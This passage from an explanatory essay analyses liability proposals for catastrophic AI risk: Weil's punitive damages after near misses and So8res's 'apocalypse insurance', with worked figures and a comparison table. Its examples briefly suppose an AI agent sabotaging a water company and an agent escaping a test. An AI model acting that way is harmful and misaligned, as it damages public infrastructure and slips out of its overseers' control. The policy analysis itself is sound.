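Weil, who is a law professor, has separately proposed a way to charge a developer before the catastrophe happens. If a smaller accident showed that the developer had been risking a disaster too large to pay for or insure, a court would add punitive damages for that risk to the ordinary damages for the accident. The award has to make up for all the times when the developer takes the risk and no accident brings it to court:

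punitive damages = expected harm that nobody could collect / probability that a near miss reaches court

Suppose an AI agent sabotages a water company and does $50 million of damage before engineers stop it. The court finds that the developer ran a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion disaster. The developer is worth $1.5 trillion, so it could not have paid for the other $8.5 trillion of harm. A 0.1% risk of that shortfall is an expected loss of $8.5 billion. If such a risk had a 10% chance of producing a near miss that reached court, the punitive damages would be $8.5 billion divided by 10%, or $85 billion. The water company would also receive $50 million for its losses.

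A developer that expected this rule would count the unpaid $8.5 billion as a cost when deciding whether to release the system. Safeguards that halved the risk would save it $4.25 billion in expected punitive damages, on top of the savings in ordinary liability.

The hardest part is establishing the 0.1% and the 10%. Each side would bring experts, and doubling one number or halving the other would double the award. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. This award would be 1,700 times the water company's losses, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the victim's losses will rarely be constitutional.

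Developers might also respond to the rule by preventing or hiding the kinds of near miss that lead to lawsuits, without making a catastrophe less likely. Judges could raise the award to account for hidden near misses, but only if they knew how many there were.

Even so, this is the only court-based proposal that could put a charge on extinction, because a court would still exist after a near miss to impose it. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If a developer had run a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the same formula with a 10% chance of a near miss would give an award of $800 billion. The $1.5 trillion developer could pay that, but it could not pay the full award for any extinction risk above about one in 530,000. It would pay nothing if extinction came without a near miss first.

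### Charging before the event

*Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) proposes that AI developers pay people in advance for putting their lives at risk, without waiting for a near miss. Ordinary insurance would be useless for this because an insurer would sell extinction cover for almost nothing, knowing that nobody could make a claim. The proposals therefore differ most in what they would charge for the risk of extinction.

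| Proposal | Who pays for a disaster, and when | What it charges for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer, afterwards | Nothing, because nobody could claim |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, afterwards | Nothing, because safe bonds would become worthless too |
| Shared residual liability | The culprit and its rivals, afterwards | Nothing, because no court could send a bill |
| Punitive damages | The developer, after a near miss | Something, if a near miss comes first |
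| Apocalypse insurance | The developer, in advance | The full risk, if an authority can estimate and collect it |

The principle resembles a trade, in that a factory that wants to release lead dust near a child's bedroom should have to buy the family's agreement or find a cleaner process. If each life is valued at $10 million, a developer that added one percentage point to the risk of extinction would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion in total. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could afford to impose a risk of at most about one in 53,000.

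Someone would have to decide how much risk each developer adds. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, half put the probability of an extinction-level event at 5% or less, while a tenth put it at 25% or more. Those figures cover AI as a whole, and experts would probably disagree even more about one company's next model. So8res suggests that prediction markets might provide the estimate. But nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so markets could at most estimate the probability of related events, such as an agent escaping a test within a year. An authority would still have to decide what those events imply about extinction.

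Setting a price would also require deciding what a life is worth. Some people would accept a small risk of death for $1,000, and others would refuse any amount, so a developer that needed everyone's agreement could never proceed. An authority could set a single payment for everyone, but that would impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

The authority wouldn't need an exact probability to stop a reckless plan. In the earlier example, a plan that added a percentage point of extinction risk raised a company's value from 98.0 to 106.7. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that gain is about $133 billion, and shareholders would reject the plan if the charge were any larger. At $10 million a life, the charge would exceed the gain if the authority thought the plan added even a one-in-600,000 risk of extinction.

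This makes apocalypse insurance more practical in one way, because nobody has to collect $800 trillion. But it also means the charge would work much like a ban on any project with a noticeable risk of extinction, including one that might cure major diseases. So8res would let developers borrow against their future success, which could make such projects affordable. But a developer could then pay with promises of an enormous future fortune without making the project any safer.

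So8res doubts that the world could run such a scheme, and favours an internationally coordinated shutdown of AI development that governments would enforce. A government that could measure a developer's risk and force it to pay billions could also order it to stop. A charge would still have an advantage where the danger was small and uncertain, because it would let developers choose the cheapest way to reduce it.

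If a legislature adopted a charge, investors would price it as they price any other tax or fine. If they saw a 10% chance of a $200 billion charge on the $1.5 trillion developer, they would deduct $20 billion from its value, whether or not they believed AI could kill everyone. The deduction would reflect the probability of extinction estimated by the authority that set the charge.
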